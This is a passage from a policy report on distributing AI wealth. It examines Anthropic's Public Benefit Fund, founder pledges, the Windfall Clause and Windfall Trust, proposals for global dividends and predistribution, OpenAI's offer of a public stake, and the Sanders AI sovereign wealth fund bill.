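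It is hard to judge how secure this makes the Trust without knowing who holds the deciding votes. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's charter shortly before the listing. The charter provided no way to convert the Trust's special share without the Trust's consent, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict the trustees' choice of directors. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust's independence depends partly on the people it is supposed to supervise.

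One term lets the company, and stockholders who have long held large stakes, enforce the trust agreement. Some critics also suspected that this was a hidden way to disempower the trustees. The milder explanation is that somebody needs the right to sue if trustees break their own rules, and a trust set up for a purpose has no ordinary beneficiaries who could do so.

The Trust can also weaken itself by leaving board seats empty. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could usually break a tie. loops urged the Trust to fill the seat.

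Mowshowitz made a different criticism, that the trustees look well suited to good governance in general but less so to AI safety. This weakness matters less for sharing money than for controlling a dangerous technology. The trustees can replace directors who refuse to share a windfall, but they cannot demand a payment. They have some indirect influence because they elect most of the board, which controls the growth of Anthropic's new fund.

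### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company was still seeking approval and had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or benefit from it.

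The stockholders have presumably approved the plan, because the shares have since been transferred. Anthropic's final prospectus, dated 19 November, records the transfer of about 847 million non-voting shares, according to *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The shares were worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83.

The prospectus also sets the baseline at $83. The board may make the first addition when the share price passes $124.50, and the second when it passes $186.75, which is 50% higher. The price must close above the target on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten must also exceed the target. This prevents a brief jump from triggering an addition.

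If the board made every permitted addition, the Fund would have received about 15% of the company after five steps, ignoring dilution. The share price would then be above $630, and Anthropic would be worth more than $10 trillion at its present number of shares. Like the windfall function, this schedule sets a larger share for a more successful company, but the board decides on each addition and can decline. 日本時事新聞 notes that Anthropic compared the plan with pay packages that give technology executives more shares as their company grows. Executives with such packages usually have a contract they can enforce, which the Fund's future beneficiaries do not have.

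Anthropic set up the Fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, rather than as a tax-exempt charity. Anthropic says this makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. The drawback is that the Fund belongs to its donor and lacks a charity's legal duty to serve charitable purposes. Until the Fund gives away or sells its shares, their value stays inside a corporate group that Anthropic's stockholders own.

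For now, Anthropic's board decides what the Fund pays out. Once the board has approved rules for the Fund, the Fund's managers will make these decisions. The first four managers are three of the company's co-founders, Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) and Jack Clark, and Shah, who chairs the Trust and helps to choose the company's directors. This arrangement is close to the executive control over donations that Larks feared. Anthropic has promised more details in the coming months, but it has not named any beneficiaries or set a timetable for payments.

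### The founders' and employees' pledges

The Fund is part of a larger plan that Anthropic says will direct about 20% of its shares to public benefit. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg estimates that each holds about 240 million shares, so the pledges cover roughly 1.3 billion shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. That is more than the Fund holds, but the prospectus confirms that the pledges are not legally binding, and each founder decides when to give and to whom. The Class F share lets the founders give away most of their wealth without losing their combined vote.

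Employees can pledge shares too, and about half do. Anthropic matches their pledges with new shares. It recorded a cost of $2.1 billion for this programme in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses.

### Comparing the sums

A holder of 5% of a company's shares has a claim on 5% of its profits. The table compares that claim, and the OpenAI Foundation's original 26%, with the annual payment under the 2020 report's illustrative rates if gross world product is $120 trillion. For simplicity, the figures exclude taxes and are for a company that pays out all its profits.

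| Annual profit | Payment under the Clause | 5% of profit | 26% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $5 billion | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $50 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.53 trillion | $76 billion | $76 billion | $397 billion |
| $5 trillion | $771 billion | $250 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| $16 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $800 billion | $4.2 trillion |

The 5% claim yields more than the Clause until annual profits reach about $1.53 trillion. At that point the Clause takes $10.8 billion from the first $1.2 trillion and 20% of the remaining $328 billion, for a total of about $76 billion. If the Fund's stake grew to 15%, that point would rise to about $4.6 trillion. The Foundation's 26% yields more than the Clause until profits reach roughly $16 trillion, or 13% of everything the world produces. Taxes lower these thresholds somewhat, because shareholders,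 unlike the Clause's recipients, have a claim only on profit after tax.

Anthropic is far below all of these levels. It had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Even if all its revenue were profit, a year at that rate would not trigger a payment under the Clause.

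The Fund nevertheless has shares worth tens of billions of dollars, because investors expect large profits later. The shares bring in no yearly income unless Anthropic pays dividends, which Mowshowitz does not expect. To raise cash, the Fund has to sell shares, and it gives up its claim to later profits on each share it sells. If it sold them all at $83 each, it would have about $70 billion to spend. If Anthropic then earned $5 trillion a year, the Fund would receive nothing more, while a Windfall Clause would bring in $771 billion every year. If Anthropic failed instead, the Fund would still have gained the $70 billion, while the Clause would never have paid anything.

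## Who would receive the money and pay it out

The 2020 report assigned the windfall to a "distributor" but left others to create it. Such a body would have to hold enormous sums, perhaps for decades, and pay them out in countries with very different laws. The Windfall Trust began as an attempt to create this distributor.

### A fund for everyone on earth

The project started at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on earth. A small part of the wealth from AI would seed the fund, which would pay income to the most economically vulnerable people first.

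Anna Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, presented the plan at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, paying the poorest first would create a steadily rising income floor. The $251 billion payment in the earlier example would come to only $31 a person if everyone shared it equally, but it would pay about 690 million of the world's poorest people a dollar a day for a year.

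The project considered several legal forms, which the Foresight Institute also lists. One was a Swiss association, which would be quick to set up and easy to change. The others were a trust in Guernsey, companies limited by guarantee in Gibraltar and Singapore, and a waqf, a perpetual endowment under Islamic law. The project expected a simple prototype to take a year and cost around 100,000 (presumably dollars) if lawyers worked for free. It expected anything more sophisticated to take over five years.

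The legal form was probably the easier part. The institute still had to find a donor, work out who would govern the fund in the absence of a worldwide electorate, and choose a formula for the payments.

In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit, which now does different work. Adrian Brown, who previously ran the Centre for Public Impact in London, is its founder and chief executive. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, describes the Trust as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for the economic effects of AI. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a conference biography, lists the Trust's concerns as lost jobs, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue.

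The Trust's main public tool is the Policy Atlas, a structured collection of proposals for responding to economic disruption. The Trust says in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* that it wants to work with national nonprofits and policymakers on plans for individual countries. It also publishes a newsletter on AI economics every two weeks. The Trust can do all of this without holding or distributing a windfall, and as of early December 2026 no global fund of the kind it first planned is known to hold any money. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund does hold shares, but it belongs to the company that donated them.

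### Where the money for a global dividend would come from

*The Missing Institution*, an essay by Yelizarova that the Trust published, keeps the original aim. It proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from wealth that AI creates. In one possible future it describes, machines do much of the work that people are now paid to do, and the income goes to the owners of AI laboratories, data centres, chipmakers and large firms that automate. Governments that rely on taxing workers' income would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Countries that depend on cheap labour or money sent home by migrants would suffer most, and they would have no AI companies of their own to tax.

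Yelizarova argues that the public has a claim to a dividend because AI systems rely on public data, shared infrastructure and accumulated knowledge. If AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright law, the public could ask for an income in exchange.

Two existing schemes show why a dividend's legal basis matters. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenues, but the state can cut it when its budget is short. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues, and tribal law protects their right to the money. Yelizarova wants people to have a similarly firm claim to a global dividend, but there is no world legislature to grant it.

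Yelizarova calls the original Windfall Clause "likely insufficient" as a source of money. Companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits, and can game a threshold or delay reaching it. A revived Clause would need tighter definitions, stronger enforcement and outside pressure. Yelizarova therefore considers three other sources.

The first is shares in the companies likely to profit. Shares are a legal claim on future value, and they would protect a fund against the evasive sale that Greenman described, because a fund that owned part of the selling company would receive its portion of the buyer's shares like every other shareholder. But the fund must acquire the shares early and guess correctly which companies will profit. The gains may go to chipmakers, or to companies that quietly automate their offices, instead of to the AI laboratories.

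AI providers could also require large customers that replace much of their workforce with AI to pay into a global fund. Companies that use AI would then contribute as well as those that make it, but a customer could switch to a provider that did not require the payment. If the providers agreed to require it, they might face the competition-law problem that Bridge raised about the Clause.

Taxes on capital income or on productivity gains from AI would not require the companies' consent, but governments would have to send part of the proceeds abroad, which few voters are likely to favour. Yelizarova accepts that this is politically unrealistic today. She expects a crisis to change what is possible, as the Depression and the Second World War did before 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in 1944 to design a new monetary system. That is a reason to have a plan ready, but weaker evidence that countries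 would adopt a global one, since a crisis can also make governments keep more money at home.

### Sharing technology and ownership

A dividend shares money after someone has earned it. Several researchers instead propose sharing the technology, or ownership of it, at an earlier stage.

In 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had published the Windfall Clause, released *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues. The paper considers sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and data, as well as access to finished systems and part of the financial proceeds. The recipients would mainly be countries that would otherwise gain little. A donor that wants to reduce poverty can give without conditions, while one that wants partners in AI governance may ask for cooperation in return. The main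 objection to sharing computing power is that it could help a recipient build dangerous systems. The main objection to sharing money, which carries less of that risk, is that the donor can stop sending it.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which the legal site *Lawfare* published in July 2024, ties the benefits to safety rules. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use their position in the chip supply chain to prevent other countries from undercutting the rules. This would give governments a practical reason to cooperate, which the Windfall Clause does not. However, people in countries that refused the rules could be denied the benefits because of their government's foreign policy, even though they would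 need them as much as people elsewhere.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue for predistribution in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, a 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. They want to spread access to AI and ownership of productive assets before the profits arrive, because a small group that already holds most of the wealth and power may have little reason to give it up later. The recipients would be workers, small businesses and citizens generally, who would not have to wait for any company to reach a profit threshold. But early owners bear the risk of failure, and nobody knows which assets will be worth owning.

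Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, examine why ownership might be safer than a cash payment. Under a universal basic income, citizens depend on the state to keep paying them after their labour has lost most of its value and they can no longer strike. If they own shares, they have a vote and a claim to dividends even if the company moves abroad. Against this, Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who do not work, so the transfers might well continue, and that people who receive cash can buy shares if they want them.

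Some people would sell their shares too soon. Yelizarova gives the example of Russia, which distributed vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many Russians needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few oligarchs ended up owning the companies. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which Yelizarova attributes to a public education campaign and a steadier economy.

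In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments anywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, while the host country regulates those companies. This would need no new global institution, and it would give foreigners a stake in the project's success. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing already partly does this. But only those with money to invest would receive anything, which excludes the people whom the Windfall Trust wanted to pay first. Buyers also pay for the profits that the market already expects, so at Anthropic's offer price of $83 they gain only if the company does better than expected. Foreign owners would also need to trust the host government not to seize their shares or tax away the gains.

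### American plans for a public stake

In the United States, politicians and companies began to discuss public ownership seriously in 2026. On 6 April OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every American citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth from AI. Altman had proposed a similar fund in 2021, which would receive shares from large corporations and pay all Americans.

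OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible grant recipients. The ideas in it did not commit OpenAI to anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treated the document as advertising by a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

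In July, the *Financial Times* reported a more specific offer, saying that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its $42.6 billion figure on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund. Under the plan, companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta would make similar gifts, though none had agreed. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. As of late October, Cellini's *A Share of the Rent* (2026) had found no reports since July that the idea had advanced.

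President Trump had said in June that the public could become a partner in AI companies. In October, Elon Musk made a separate, private promise to give every child in America one share in 2027 of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. At $146 a share, the gift to about 72 million children would cost roughly $10.5 billion. Trump said the shares would go through Trump Accounts, which are government investment accounts for children. Cellini notes that the rules generally prevent families from selling donated stock until five years have passed or the child turns 17. This would prevent a repeat of the Russian voucher sales, but one share per child is a very small stake, and Musk had not explained how the transfer would work.

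### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a much larger plan on 18 June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require AI companies to give half their shares to the government. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, and it counts data centres, AI chips and advanced robots as well as AI models. The requirement would not depend on profit, so Anthropic would owe half its stock, although it would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause.

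Companies would pay with new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's percentage. The OpenAI Foundation's original 26% would become 13%. Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also requires a matching payment whenever a company later issues shares, such as to employees. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off their AI operations.

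A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose the members from lists provided by House and Senate leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They would vote the government's shares and place representatives on company boards, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The representatives could pursue these aims even at the expense of the company's financial interests.

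The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that distributing 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 for each American, or about $350 billion in total. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion, roughly 2.7 times Nvidia's annual profit in the earlier example. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, so the early payments could be far below $1,000.

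Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026.

### The government as shareholder and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to restrict it. Axios raised this concern about OpenAI's offer because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. Zuckerman (2026) also warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

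Under OpenAI's plan, the government would have little financial reason to avoid safety rules that lower the company's value. If a rule cut that value by a fifth, the government would lose about $8.5 billion on paper, a small amount relative to the federal budget. The more plausible risk is that OpenAI would gain political favour. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to do so.

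Under the Sanders bill, the same fall in value across the industry would eventually reduce each American's yearly payment by about $200, and voters would notice. Sanders expects the opposite effect, because the commission's votes would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful projects. The result would depend on whether the president and Congress appointed people who cared more about safety or about the payments.

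Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would also have a reason to keep the companies from failing. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that government representatives with the same goals on every board could lead rivals to coordinate. The bill prohibits such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Coordination on prices is a serious worry, but some coordination might help safety, since an owner with half of every competing laboratory gains little when one overtakes another. Bova and colleagues' model suggests that such an owner would have less reason to cut corners to win.

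### The people whom national funds leave out

OpenAI's plan and the Sanders bill would both pay only Americans. The bill's findings describe AI as "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", which is hard to reconcile with payments to about 4% of the world's people. The table shows how a wider distribution would change the sums, assuming a yearly payout of 5% of the shares' value, 340 million Americans and a world population of eight billion.

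| Plan | Value of the public's shares | Yearly payment if only Americans receive it | Yearly payment if everyone on earth receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives 5% | $42.6 billion | $6 | $0.27 |
| All companies covered by the Sanders bill give 5% | $700 billion | $103 | $4 |
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $1,030 | $44 |

A payment of $44 a year is about three weeks' income for someone who lives on two dollars a day, but it is a poor substitute for $1,030 for an American, which explains why a senator would not propose it. A fund that paid the poorest first could give them much more, but the companies and the legislature that could create it are in the United States, where voters would receive almost nothing from it.
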